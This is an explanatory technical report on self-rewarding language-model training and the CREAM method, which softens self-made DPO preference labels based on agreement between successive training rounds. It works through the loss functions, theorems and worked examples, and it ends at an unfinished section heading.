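# Regularising self-labelled preference training by agreement between training rounds

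## How a model comes to train on its own overconfident labels

Self-rewarding training fine-tunes a large language model on preference labels that the model makes itself. In each round, the model writes several answers to a prompt and ranks them, and training then makes the top answer more probable relative to the bottom one. The resulting model repeats the process in the next round. Developers save the cost of human labels but lose an outside check on the ranking. When two answers are about equally good, their ranking is close to random. Training still treats it as certain, and the error passes into the model that labels the next round's answers.

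As a remedy, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) proposed ranking the answers a second time with the model from the previous round, and trusting the labels less when the two rankings disagree. They called this method CREAM (Consistency Regularized Self-Rewarding Language Model). Both the problem and the remedy depend on the loss function that most of these methods share.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

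A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The mark records which answer won and nothing about by how much. To train on such marks, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer a reward r, a number that stands for its quality, and sets the probability that answer A beats answer B to

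P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) is the logistic function. Only the difference between the rewards matters. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, A wins with probability σ(1) = 0.73. With equal rewards each answer wins half the time.

The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a separate reward model to human comparisons and then trains the language model to score highly on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. They start from the same goal, which is to earn a high reward r without drifting far from a fixed reference model π_ref, with a parameter β that sets the penalty for drift. The model π that does this best gives an answer y the probability

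π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z depends on the prompt alone. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β (log π(y) − log π_ref(y)) + β log Z. The last term is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels from the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a reward that one can read off from two sets of probabilities. The difference log π(y) − log π_ref(y) is the implicit reward of the answer.

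Suppose the reference model gives answer A a log-probability of −42 and the trained model gives it −40. A's implicit reward is the difference, 2. Answer B goes from −35 to −36, so its implicit reward is −1. B is still more probable than A, but A has the higher implicit reward because the reward measures how much training changed each answer's log-probability. The pair's margin is β times the difference between the chosen answer's implicit reward and the rejected answer's. If A is the chosen answer and β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, and the Bradley-Terry probability that A is preferred to B is σ(0.3) = 0.57.

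Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to make the marked winners probable under this formula. Its loss on one pair is −log σ(margin). The gradient of the loss raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of σ(−margin), times β:

| Margin | Probability that the chosen answer wins | DPO loss | Weight on the update |
|---|---|---|---|
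| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The weight shrinks as the margin grows, so DPO trains less on pairs that the model already orders correctly. But the weight never reaches zero. Increasing the margin always lowers the loss, because the formula assumes that the chosen answer wins with probability 1. A preference label treated this way is called a hard label. A soft label gives the chosen answer a winning probability below 1, so the loss reaches its minimum at a finite margin.

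### One round of self-rewarding training

In the original DPO recipe, people supply the labels. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model being trained supply them instead. Later papers have kept their numbering of the models. M0 is the initial model, in their case Llama 2 70B. M1 is M0 after supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of human origin, some of which taught it to grade answers. M2 is M1 after one round of preference training, M3 is M2 after another, and so on.

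In the first round, a separate, fixed model supplied new prompts, and M1 wrote four answers to each. M1 then scored each answer out of 5, using a judging prompt that gave one point each for qualities such as relevance, usefulness and clarity. The scores varied between attempts, so Yuan and colleagues averaged three for each answer. They paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one and dropped the prompt if the scores were equal. This left 3,964 pairs, which they used to train M1 into M2 with DPO. In the second round, M2 wrote and scored the answers, and training on 6,942 pairs produced M3.

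The model's answers improved from round to round. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.9% for M1 to 15.4% for M2 and 20.4% for M3. The model also became a slightly better judge. On held-out answers that people had ranked, its scores matched the human order for 78.7% of pairs at M1 and 81.7% at M3. So the loop can improve its own labels as well as spoil them. But Yuan and colleagues called the results preliminary, since they had run only three iterations in a single setting, and even the M3 judge disagreed with people on almost one pair in five. Any such disagreement in the training data becomes a hard label. This report uses "plain self-rewarding" to mean a loop in which the model trains on its own hard labels in every round, without regularisation.

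Judging answers from a prompt is hard for a small model because it has to interpret the grading instructions before applying them. Wang and colleagues, who worked with models of about 7 billion parameters, ranked answers by implicit reward instead, so the model didn't have to generate a verdict. This reward is an answer's log-probability under the current model minus its log-probability under M0. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) had already built a training loop on the same kind of score, but it used the previous round's model as the reference instead of M0 and mixed some of the original preference data back in each round.

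The two ways of scoring often give different labels, even though both come from the same model. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for three rounds with a judging prompt and compared its verdicts with its implicit rewards. (They count from the fine-tuned model, so their M0 corresponds to M1 in the numbering above.) On newly generated pairs the two disagreed 49.5%, 50.3% and 52.5% of the time in successive rounds, about as often as random labels would. Where one answer is better, one of the two scores must be wrong in every disagreement, so their average accuracy on such pairs cannot much exceed 75% and could be a good deal lower.

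The two scores also differ in how often they tie. A judging prompt can give both answers a 4, in which case the pair drops out. Averaging three noisy scores already weakens this filter, because a 4 against a 3.67 counts as a win. Implicit rewards are sums of many log-probabilities and almost never tie, so every prompt yields a winner and a loser, even if all its answers are equally good.

### How a near-tie becomes an error

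Suppose M1 writes two answers to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" that a careful reader would call equally good. Answer A has an implicit reward of 4 and answer B has 3, because A opens with a phrase that was common in the fine-tuning data. Multiplying the difference by β = 0.1 gives a margin of 0.1, so M1's Bradley-Terry probability that A wins is 0.525, which the labelling rule replaces with 1.

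Training now pushes the margin up. If it reaches 2, the loss on the pair falls from 0.64 to 0.13. But the average loss under the true preference, in which each answer wins half the time, rises from 0.69 to 1.13. The label was more certain than the evidence justified, and the model has learned that excess certainty.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) show in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that if people prefer the first answer with probability γ, the ideal margin is proportional to log(γ/(1 − γ)), which is zero for a true tie. They also tested how ties affect DPO in practice. For each sentence in a translation set, they sampled 32 translations and scored them with an automatic quality metric. They built a clear pair from the best and worst translations and a tied pair from the two with the closest scores, labelling the marginally better one as the winner.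 Adding the tied pairs to the clear ones made the trained model translate worse at nearly every distance from the reference model. The same happened on a summarisation task. This is direct evidence that hard labels on near-ties do harm, even in a single round of training.

Those labels came from a metric outside the model, so they cause less overconfidence than labels the model makes itself. Outside labels on near-ties point each way about equally often, so their effects partly cancel over many pairs. The models that Chen and colleagues trained with tied pairs gave new tied pairs probabilities centred near 0.5, as they should. Labels from the implicit reward do not cancel like this within a round. The labelling rule that Wang and colleagues derive chooses the label that gives the current model the lowest DPO loss, so the label always has the same sign as the model's current margin. A model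 that slightly favours a certain opening phrase will mark the answer with that phrase as chosen in pair after pair.

The two answers then don't differ in quality, so the update raises the probability of whatever A has and B lacks, here the opening phrase. M2 writes more answers with that opening and also assigns them higher implicit rewards, because an answer's implicit reward is the amount by which training has raised its probability above M0's. The next ranking therefore favours answers with the phrase, and a new set of hard labels rewards it again. A similar process may explain the growth in length that Yuan and colleagues observed, from an average of 1,092 for M1's answers to 2,552 for M3's, though their data cannot show whether the longer answers were also better.

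Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, measured how much of the damage comes from this inheritance. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer safely, using labels from a judging prompt, and flipped some correct labels in the first round only. This left 72.1% of the labels in agreement with GPT-5, the reference standard. They then continued training the resulting model in two ways. In one branch, the current model judged its own answers, as in ordinary self-rewarding. In the other, a frozen copy of the initial model judged them, while the policy kept training on new answers. By the third round, answer quality had dropped a further 12.8 points in the first branch and 0.1 points in the second. When the flips left only 17.0% of the first-round labels correct, the further drops were 48.8 and 6.0 points.

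The flipped labels in this experiment were random mistakes rather than near-ties, and the comparison covers one model and one task. With no labels flipped, 84.8% of the initial labels agreed with GPT-5 and self-judging improved the answers, so the loop can work despite a fair number of errors. The experiment does isolate the mechanism, though, because the frozen judge was no more accurate than the model it was copied from. Keeping the judge fixed was enough to stop nearly all of the further decline in the milder case.

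### Labels from outside, and a substitute for them

When labels come from people, or from a stronger external model that stays fixed, a wrong label in round one does not make the labeller worse in round two. These sources still have flaws. People also label near-ties more or less at random, and the language model can learn to exploit a fixed reward model's biases. But developers can ask an outside source how close a pair is. According to Chen and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 kept only pairs in which the chosen answer was rated better or significantly better. Yuan and colleagues turned to self-rewarding because human labels are limited in quantity and quality, and a frozen reward model cannot improve along with the language model.

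A self-labelling model needs a second source of information about which pairs are near-ties, for two reasons. First, its own margins on ties are often large. When Chen and colleagues trained a model on clear pairs alone, which is the usual practice, it gave most new tied pairs a winning probability close to 0 or 1. Second, even an accurate probability would be useless as a soft label. If the model already gives a pair 0.525, training on a label of 0.525 produces zero gradient, so the model learns nothing.

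Wang and colleagues reason that several external reward models would disagree about answers of similar quality, and that this disagreement would be a reason to distrust the label. Self-rewarding has no external models, so they use the model from the previous round as a second judge. After M2 ranks a set of answers, M1 ranks the same answers, and the more the two rankings disagree, the softer the labels used to train M3. However, M2 was trained from M1, on M1's labels, so the two may well agree on a mistake that M2 inherited.

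## The mathematical case for softening self-made labels

Before introducing a second ranking, Wang and colleagues work out why hard labels go wrong in a self-labelling loop and what form a softer label should take. They start from a single loss that covers preference training with labels from any source.

### Labelling, then learning

Write m for the margin of an answer y over another answer y′, and P = σ(m) for the Bradley-Terry probability that y wins. The label z is 1 if y counts as the winner and 0 if y′ does. The DPO loss on the pair is then

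−z log P − (1 − z) log(1 − P).

Wang and colleagues average this loss over pairs of answers that the current model generates, and add the ordinary supervised loss on a small set of human-written examples. The same total loss applies whether z comes from human preferences, a stronger model's judgments or the model's own judgments.

In self-rewarding, z depends on the parameters that training adjusts, so Wang and colleagues minimise the loss in two alternating steps. In the labelling step, they hold the model fixed and choose the z that minimises the loss. A label of 1 gives a loss of −log P and a label of 0 gives −log(1 − P), so 1 minimises the loss whenever P is at least ½, meaning that y's implicit reward is at least as high as the other response's. In the learning step, they hold the labels fixed and adjust the model to lower the loss.

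When each pair is given the label with the lower loss, its loss becomes log(1 + exp(−|m|)), which depends on the size of the margin m but not its sign. The model can therefore lower the loss by widening every margin in the direction it already has. The preference term does not compare labels with evidence from outside the model.

Suppose nine in ten careful readers would prefer answer B, but the model gives answer A a margin of 0.1. The labelling step marks A as the winner because that gives a loss of 0.64, while marking B would give 0.74. If training then raises the margin to 2, the loss on this label falls to 0.13, but the average loss measured against the readers' preferences rises from 0.73 to 1.93. In the next round, A is further ahead and gets the same label again.

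Wrong labels are less of a problem in real training than this single pair suggests. All pairs share one set of parameters, so many correct labels can outweigh a wrong one on a similar pair, and the supervised examples keep the model close to some human text. That may be how the training loop of Yuan and colleagues improved the model's judgements. But any such correction has to come from how the model generalises, because the labelling rule always agrees with the model's current preference.

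Wang and colleagues compare their two steps to expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure for fitting a model when some labels are missing. It usually fills in a missing label with the model's current probability instead of 0 or 1. Here that label would be P, which produces no gradient. Rounding P to 0 or 1 produces a gradient but also introduces the overconfidence.

### What the convergence theorem proves

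Theorem 3.1 of the CREAM paper is a convergence result for the labelling and learning steps. It assumes that the learning step has a solution and that the supervised loss is never negative. Neither step can raise the loss, because the labelling step picks the labels that minimise it and the learning step picks the best parameters for those labels. From this, Wang and colleagues conclude that the loss converges because it is "upper bounded by 0".

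They must mean bounded below, because a decreasing sequence that is only bounded above may not converge. For example, the sequence −1, −2, −3 and so on never exceeds 0 but does not converge. This is easy to fix, since the DPO loss is minus the logarithm of a probability and cannot be negative. A decreasing sequence of these losses is therefore bounded below by 0 and converges.

The assumption that the learning step has a solution is harder to justify. With a hard label, a larger margin always gives a lower loss, so a sufficiently flexible model can approach the lowest possible loss without reaching it. This matters little in practice, because the proof requires only that the learning step not raise the loss, which a short training run can achieve.

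Even after these repairs, the theorem proves only that the loss values converge. It doesn't imply that the parameters converge or that the answers improve. In the example with A and B, the loss falls steadily towards 0 as the model becomes certain of the wrong answer.

The proof also treats the loss as one fixed function of the parameters and labels. In the method itself, the current model generates the pairs, so the loss is averaged over different answers in each round. The argument is sound within a round, but the new model's loss on the old pairs is a poor guide to its loss on the new ones. Suppose half the pairs in one round have a margin of 0 and half a margin of 2, for an average loss of 0.41. If the updated model writes more uniform answers, so that nine pairs in ten have a margin of 0, the loss on the new pairs rises to 0.64 even though both steps worked as intended. In the extreme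 case, a model that always writes the same answer to a prompt produces pairs of identical texts, which have a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.69, the highest that any pair can have after relabelling.

The argument holds for a fixed pool of prompts and answers but not for the loop that Wang and colleagues run. In that loop, the preference part of the loss stays between 0 and 0.69 after each labelling step, so it cannot diverge, but it can still go up and down indefinitely.

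*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses the effect of changing samples in a training loop where each round's policy helps supply the next round's answers and reference model. It keeps the preferences fixed, as a table of the probabilities that each answer beats each other answer, so the labels never deteriorate. The loop can still fail when the updates are large and most samples come from the current model. The policy can then oscillate forever if the preferences are cyclic (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A). It can collapse onto a few answers if the preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that an answer's advantage never shrinks against opponents further down the ranking.

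Implicit rewards give each answer a single score, and every Bradley-Terry model is strongly transitive, so the labels within one round cannot form a cycle. Collapse is therefore the more relevant danger for self-rewarding. Chen, He and colleagues also prove convergence for some gentler settings. Most of their analysis concerns IPO, a relative of DPO, but they report similar behaviour for DPO itself. A convergence theorem for the real loop would also need to limit how far the samples and the reference may move between rounds, and Theorem 3.1 has no such conditions.

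### A penalty on confident preferences

To restrain the model's confidence, Wang and colleagues add a penalty to the loss on each pair:

R = −log P − log(1 − P).

This is the DPO loss for a win by y plus the DPO loss for a win by y′. It is smallest at P = ½, where it equals 2 log 2, or 1.39. It rises to 2.41 at P = 0.9 and 4.62 at P = 0.99, and grows without limit as P approaches 0 or 1.

Lemma 3.2 relates the penalty to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Let u be a fair coin, which gives each answer a probability of ½. The divergence of P from u is

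KL(u, P) = ½ log(½ / P) + ½ log(½ / (1 − P)) = −log 2 − ½ log P − ½ log(1 − P).

Doubling both sides and rearranging gives

R = 2 KL(u, P) + 2 log 2.

Wang and colleagues leave out the constant 2 log 2, which does not affect training because its gradient is zero. They state the result as an average over sampled pairs, though it holds for each pair separately. Their appendix proof also omits some minus signs and ends with KL(P, u), a different penalty with the two distributions swapped. This penalty equals log 2 minus the entropy of P, and adding it to the DPO loss would not produce a soft label. The calculation above confirms the lemma as stated in the main text, apart from the constant.

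The penalty's formula contains no measure of answer quality, although Wang and colleagues describe the penalty as keeping the model from overconfidence about answers of similar quality. If the model gives two pairs the same P, the penalty pulls both towards an even split with the same force, even if the answers in one pair are nearly equal and the other pair has one excellent answer and one useless one. Only the weight on the penalty can make it treat such pairs differently.

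### From the penalty to a soft label

Let λ be that weight, and suppose the labelling step has marked y as the winner. The DPO loss plus the weighted penalty is

−log P + λ(−log P − log(1 − P)) = −(1 + λ) log P − λ log(1 − P).

The two coefficients add up to 1 + 2λ. Dividing by this sum changes the scale of the loss but not the location of its minimum, and leaves

−C log P − (1 − C) log(1 − P), with C = (1 + λ) / (1 + 2λ).

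By Theorem 3.3, this is equivalent to the DPO loss with a soft label C in place of the hard label 1. In code, one computes the ordinary DPO loss and the loss with the two answers swapped, then adds them with weights C and 1 − C. Any supervised loss must also be divided by 1 + 2λ.

When λ = 0, there is no penalty and the formula gives C = 1, the hard label. The text beside the theorem incorrectly gives C = 0. The slip probably arose because the appendix uses C for the weight on the swapped pair, λ / (1 + 2λ), which is 0 when λ = 0.

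As λ grows from zero, C falls from 1 towards ½ but never reaches it, so no penalty on confidence corresponds to a value below ½. Such a value reverses the label, making training favour the answer the model ranked lower. Wang and colleagues allow such reversals where the evidence suggests that the ranking is wrong. That may be reasonable, but it needs a separate justification because Theorem 3.3 covers only values above ½.

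### The margin at which training stops

The gradient shows what the soft label changes. As m increases, the term −C log P changes at a rate of −C(1 − P) and the term −(1 − C) log(1 − P) at a rate of (1 − C)P. Added together, these give

dL/dm = P − C.

Training raises the margin while P is below C and lowers it once P is above C. The slope is zero only at P = C. Since P = σ(m), the best margin is

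m* = log(C / (1 − C)) = log((1 + λ) / λ).

The table gives this margin for several weights. The last column gives the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one, divided by the same odds under the reference model. This ratio is calculated from the margin with β = 0.1, the value Wang and colleagues use.

| Penalty weight λ | Soft label C | Best margin | Multiple of the reference odds at β = 0.1 |
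|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | unbounded | unbounded |
| 0.125 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 3.5 billion |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.10 | 59,049 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 1,024 |
| very large | close to 0.50 | close to 0 | close to 1 |

These multiples apply to whole answers. For two answers of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), a factor of 3.5 billion shifts the difference between their log-probabilities by an average of about 0.11 per token. So a soft label of 0.9 removes the incentive for unlimited confidence but still allows a large change.

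Training may also stop well before the margin reaches its best value. Wang and colleagues make one pass over each round's pairs at a low learning rate. While a pair's margin is still near 0, a hard label pushes it up with a strength of 0.5 and a soft label of 0.9 with a strength of 0.4, so the soft label acts like ordinary DPO with a weight of 0.8. At a margin of 4, the hard label still pushes the margin up, with a strength of 0.02, but the soft label pushes it down with a strength of 0.08. Wang and colleagues argue that a smaller weight on the DPO loss cannot reproduce this behaviour, and they tested the two methods against each other.

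The right value of C depends on the pair. The ideal margin that Chen, Yang and colleagues found corresponds to C = γ, the probability that people would prefer the marked winner. On a true tie, a soft label of 0.9 would, at its best margin, leave the average loss at 1.20 instead of 0.69. If the label is plainly wrong, with γ = 0.1, the average loss at that margin rises to 2.08, while with a hard label it can grow without limit. Softening a bad label therefore limits the damage, and a good estimate of γ would prevent it. However, a soft label of 0.5 discards a useful label if people would favour the marked winner nine to one.

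The algebra so far does not show how to set C. Wang and colleagues set it from Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree, using the approximation C ≈ 1 − λ, which is accurate only for small λ. The derivation supports using soft labels in general, but whether agreement between rounds is a good estimate of γ is an empirical question.

### Earlier remedies for labels that are too certain

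DPO has trouble with labels that are completely certain, even when people supply them. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, traced this to the quantity that DPO maximises. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, that quantity is the expected log-odds of winning, log(q / (1 − q)), where q is the probability of a win, minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Log-odds grow without limit as q approaches 1, so the penalty cannot offset them. If y always beats y′, the optimal policy gives y′ a probability of zero, whatever the weight on the penalty.

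This can happen even when the true preference is not certain. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider a pair on which y wins with probability 0.8. With only a few comparisons, y may win every one, which makes the preference look deterministic. It would win three out of three about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and with a single comparison the observed rate is always 0 or 1. The problem is worst for a model that labels by implicit reward, because ranking the same two answers again gives the same label and adds no information.

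The older method, which trains a separate reward model, may be less prone to this problem, according to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues. Developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite even when the labels are all 0 or 1, and this keeps the policy closer to the reference. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks this protection, though stopping training early can restore some of it.

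Their own remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO), which maximises the probability of winning instead of its log-odds. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the drift penalty keeps its force. In practice IPO fits a squared loss. Let h be the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected one's, before scaling by β. Each label enters the loss in both orders, with a target of 1/β when the winner comes first and 0 when the loser does. The sum of the two squares is smallest halfway between these targets, which gives the form that *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) uses for a single pair:

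(h − 1/(2β))².

Since the margin is βh, IPO's target margin is 0.5 on every pair, whatever the value of β. The Bradley-Terry probability at that margin is 0.62, so on a single pair IPO has the same optimum as DPO with a soft label of 0.62. Beyond that margin, IPO's pull back towards the target grows in proportion to the excess, while the soft label's pull never exceeds 0.38. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) attributes IPO's regularising effect to its quadratic loss and notes that the minimiser of DPO's loss on a finite dataset is not regularised in this way.

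IPO uses the same target for a near-tie as for a clear win, so it limits overconfidence without identifying where it occurs. A soft label could do more if C varies with the evidence on each pair, or at least on each round.

One objection to IPO also applies to soft labels, because both losses depend only on the margin between two answers. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls the ratio between the two answers' probabilities but not how far either probability moves from the reference model's. If the log-probabilities of both answers drop by 20, the margin is unchanged, and the lost probability moves to texts outside the comparison. Wang and colleagues concede that both log-probabilities may fall during training, as other researchers have observed with DPO. A finite best margin therefore does not keep the whole model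 near its reference.

Practitioners had also used soft labels with DPO before CREAM, in a method called conservative or label-smoothed DPO (cDPO). They assume that a fixed fraction ε of the labels is wrong and train with a soft label of 1 − ε. CREAM's loss has the same form, but Wang and colleagues set ε from the model's own rankings instead of by hand.

*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) calls label smoothing a heuristic and proposes a different correction, rDPO, with a bound on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one. The correction assumes that each label has flipped at random with a known probability ε. Write ℓ(m) for the DPO loss, −log σ(m). The corrected loss is

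[(1 − ε) ℓ(m) − ε ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

To see why it works, suppose y is the true winner. With probability 1 − ε the label is correct and the loss is as written. With probability ε the two answers are swapped, which also swaps ℓ(m) and ℓ(−m). Averaging over both cases cancels the ℓ(−m) terms and leaves exactly ℓ(m), the loss on a clean label. rDPO beat both DPO and cDPO in tests with two policy models, one of them Llama 2 7B with GPT-4 as the evaluator.

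The minus sign makes rDPO nearly the opposite of label smoothing. On any single pair, rDPO pushes the margin in the label's direction harder than DPO does, and it keeps pushing however large the margin gets. It relies on other pairs to offset the effect of a wrong label. If flips are independent, the pairs that favour a certain phrase by mistake will be balanced by others that count against it. Self-made labels break this assumption because their errors favour the same things in pair after pair. So rDPO's success on random flips is no reason to expect it to help in a self-rewarding loop, and its advantage over cDPO on random flips is not evidence against using soft labels in such a loop.

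The closest precedent for the loop comes from computer vision. In self-training, a classifier labels unlabelled images and then trains on those labels. *Confidence Regularized Self-Training* (Zou et al., 2019) added penalties on overconfidence to that cycle, and Wang and colleagues cite it as a parallel to the two steps of labelling and learning. The parallel is limited because a language model writes new answers in every round, which changes the set it labels. An image classifier relabels a fixed set of images, so an argument like the proof of Theorem 3.1 can apply from one round to the next.

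### A guarantee for the loop without a penalty

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first rigorous guarantees for iterative self-rewarding training. Their training loop has no term like CREAM's. If repeating that loop were enough to improve the model, there would be little need to soften its labels. Whether it is enough depends on their assumptions and how they define success.

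The reward is an answer's log-probability under the current model, without subtracting a reference model's log-probability. In each round, the model writes n pairs of answers. For each pair, training fits the next model so that β times the difference in the answers' implicit rewards, measured relative to the current model, matches the difference in their log-probabilities under the current model. The loss is the squared error of this fit. There are no hard labels, and a small difference in reward gives a small target.

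An exact fit gives every answer a new probability proportional to its old one raised to the power 1 + 1/β. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and the only alternative 0.4. With β = 0.1, the exponent is 11, and one exact update changes the probabilities to 0.989 and 0.011. The update sharpens the model's existing preferences without changing their order.

The main guarantee, Theorem 5.3, rests on four conditions:

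- The class of models under training contains the exact solution of each round's objective.
- On every prompt and in every round, the model's most probable answer has a probability of at least c, which is above 0.
- The log-probability of that answer exceeds the runner-up's by at least γ′, also on every prompt and in every round. (Fu and colleagues write γ, which has another meaning above.)
- The parameter β is small, at most of the order of 1/√n.

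After T rounds, consider the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own most probable answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, Fu and colleagues prove that this share is at most

(1 / (γ′δ√n)) · [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

Here κ₀ measures how unsure the initial model is. It is the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the model's top answer. The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially as the number of rounds grows, and Fu and colleagues conclude that iteration overcomes a poor start. For a single round, by contrast, they construct a hard case where any algorithm fails on a share of prompts that grows with √(κ₀/n). An algorithm fails on a prompt when the model gives its own top answer a probability of at most ½.

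However, c is by definition a minimum over all rounds, including the initial model, so the initial model's top answers all have a probability of at least c and κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c. The term that shrinks with extra rounds is never larger than the one that remains, so extra rounds can at most halve the bound. The bound is also very loose for long answers. If the most probable token has a probability of 0.9 at each of 200 steps, the whole answer has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Even with γ′δ = 1 and no hidden factors, n would have to exceed a billion pairs per round before the bound fell below 1.

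The theorem treats confidence as success. It bounds the final model's probability for whichever answer it ranks highest, and does not measure whether that answer is good. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". In the example above, the update to 0.989 counts as progress even if the other answer was correct. Fu and colleagues also describe their result as a safeguard against a flawed model that amplifies its own biases, but a model can satisfy the bound by amplifying them.

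The guarantee is therefore compatible with the case for regularising. In both analyses, a self-labelling loop increases a model's confidence in what it already prefers. Fu and colleagues treat this as the goal, while Wang and colleagues treat it as a hazard when the preference has little support. The two loops also use different rewards and losses, so a theorem about one does not transfer directly to the other. The guarantee is weakest for near-ties, the cases that motivate CREAM. Fu and colleagues set aside exact ties as negligible, but the bound contains 1/γ′, where γ′ is the smallest gap on any prompt. If one prompt has two phrasings of the same answer whose log-probabilities differ by 0.01, the bound grows a hundredfold relative to a gap of 1.

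Sharpening can still help when a model's most probable answer is usually right, because the model becomes more accurate as it gives that answer more often. Fu and colleagues cite work on reasoning tasks in which log-probability rewards outperformed trained reward models. On such tasks, soft labels would slow the model's progress for little benefit. The value of softening depends on how often the model's preferred answer is the better one, and on whether the signal that sets C distinguishes those cases from the rest.

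## How agreement between rounds is measured and used in training

Wang and colleagues give fourteen lines of pseudocode (Algorithm 1) for turning the agreement between two rounds' rankings into CREAM's soft label C. The algorithm takes a small set of human-written examples, a larger set of prompts without answers, and the initial model M0.

### From five answers to one number

Line 2 fine-tunes M0 on the human-written examples to produce M1. In the theory, the supervised loss on these examples stays in the objective throughout, but Wang and colleagues' algorithm uses it only in this step, so the later rounds train only on the model's own labels.

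In each preference round, the current model first generates N answers to every prompt (line 5). Suppose N is five and the current model, M2, answers one prompt with V, W, X, Y and Z. Line 6 computes each answer's implicit reward under M2, with M0 as the reference, and line 7 ranks the answers by this score. Lines 8 and 9 do the same with M1 in place of M2. This second ranking only requires computing the probability of existing text, which takes much less compute than generating it.

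| Answer | Log-probability under M0 | Under M1 | Under M2 | Reward and rank, M2 | Reward and rank, M1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | −60 | −55 | −51 | 9 (1st) | 5 (2nd) |
| W | −48 | −42 | −41 | 7 (2nd) | 6 (1st) |
| X | −72 | −69 | −68 | 4 (3rd) | 3 (3rd) |
| Y | −55 | −54 | −52 | 3 (4th) | 1 (5th) |
| Z | −40 | −38 | −39 | 1 (5th) | 2 (4th) |

Line 10 compares the two rankings, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, using Kendall's tau. This is the number of pairs that the rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Five answers form ten pairs. M1 and M2 disagree on V against W and on Y against Z, and they agree on the other eight, so

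τ = (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6.

Tau depends only on order. A disagreement counts the same whether the two scores are nearly equal or far apart.

Line 11 rescales τ to C = (τ + 1)/2 and averages the result over all prompts. Since implicit rewards almost never tie, C is the share of pairs that the two models order the same way. If every prompt gave a τ of 0.6, C would be 0.8, meaning the models agreed on eight pairs in ten.

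On their conference poster, Wang and colleagues describe C as measured by the Kendall correlation and leave out the rescaling, but an implementation needs it. As the previous section showed, the slope of the loss is P − C, where P is the model's probability that the chosen answer wins. If C were a raw Kendall correlation of −0.2, the slope would be positive at every margin and training would lower the margin without limit.

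Lines 12 and 13 build two datasets. The first pairs the top answer under the current model with the bottom one, so V is chosen and Z is rejected. (The printed formula picks the top answer twice, but the text makes the intention clear.) The second dataset contains the same pair in reverse. Line 14 then trains the model on

C × (DPO loss for V over Z) + (1 − C) × (DPO loss for Z over V).

With C = 0.8, this loss is smallest when P is 0.8, which corresponds to a margin of log(0.8/0.2) = log 4, or about 1.39. W, X and Y helped set C, but the model doesn't train on them.

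Wang and colleagues say CREAM has an advantage over ensembles of reward models because it stores and evaluates only the latest two checkpoints. From the second preference round onwards, however, it also needs M0, because both implicit rewards subtract M0's log-probability.

### The exception in the first round

In the first preference round, the previous model is M0. Its implicit reward is M0's log-probability minus the same log-probability, which is zero for every answer, so this reward cannot rank them. Wang and colleagues therefore rank by M0's log-probability alone in this round, while M1 still ranks by implicit reward. The commands they published with their code match this description, turning the reference model on when scoring with M1 and off when scoring with M0.

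This comparison mixes two different quantities, since M1's score is log π₁ − log π₀ and M0's score is log π₀. Because log π₀ appears in both with opposite signs, the rankings tend to disagree even if the two models would rank the answers similarly on the same kind of score.

Answer length can make this worse. Suppose every token has a log-probability of −1.0 under M0 and −0.9 under M1. A 50-token answer then scores −50 under M0 and has an implicit reward of 5 under M1. A 200-token answer scores −200 and has an implicit reward of 20. M0 ranks the shorter answer first and M1 ranks the longer one first, although each model gives every token the same log-probability. The two models would rank five answers of different lengths in exactly opposite orders, giving a tau of −1 and a C of 0.

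Real answers differ in more than length, so the effect would be weaker in practice. But text sampled from M1 tends to be more probable under M1 than under M0, and the difference in log probability adds up over a long answer. In later rounds both scores subtract log π₀, and this shared term makes the rankings more similar instead. Values of C from the first round are therefore not on the same scale as those from later rounds.

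### From disagreement to a penalty weight

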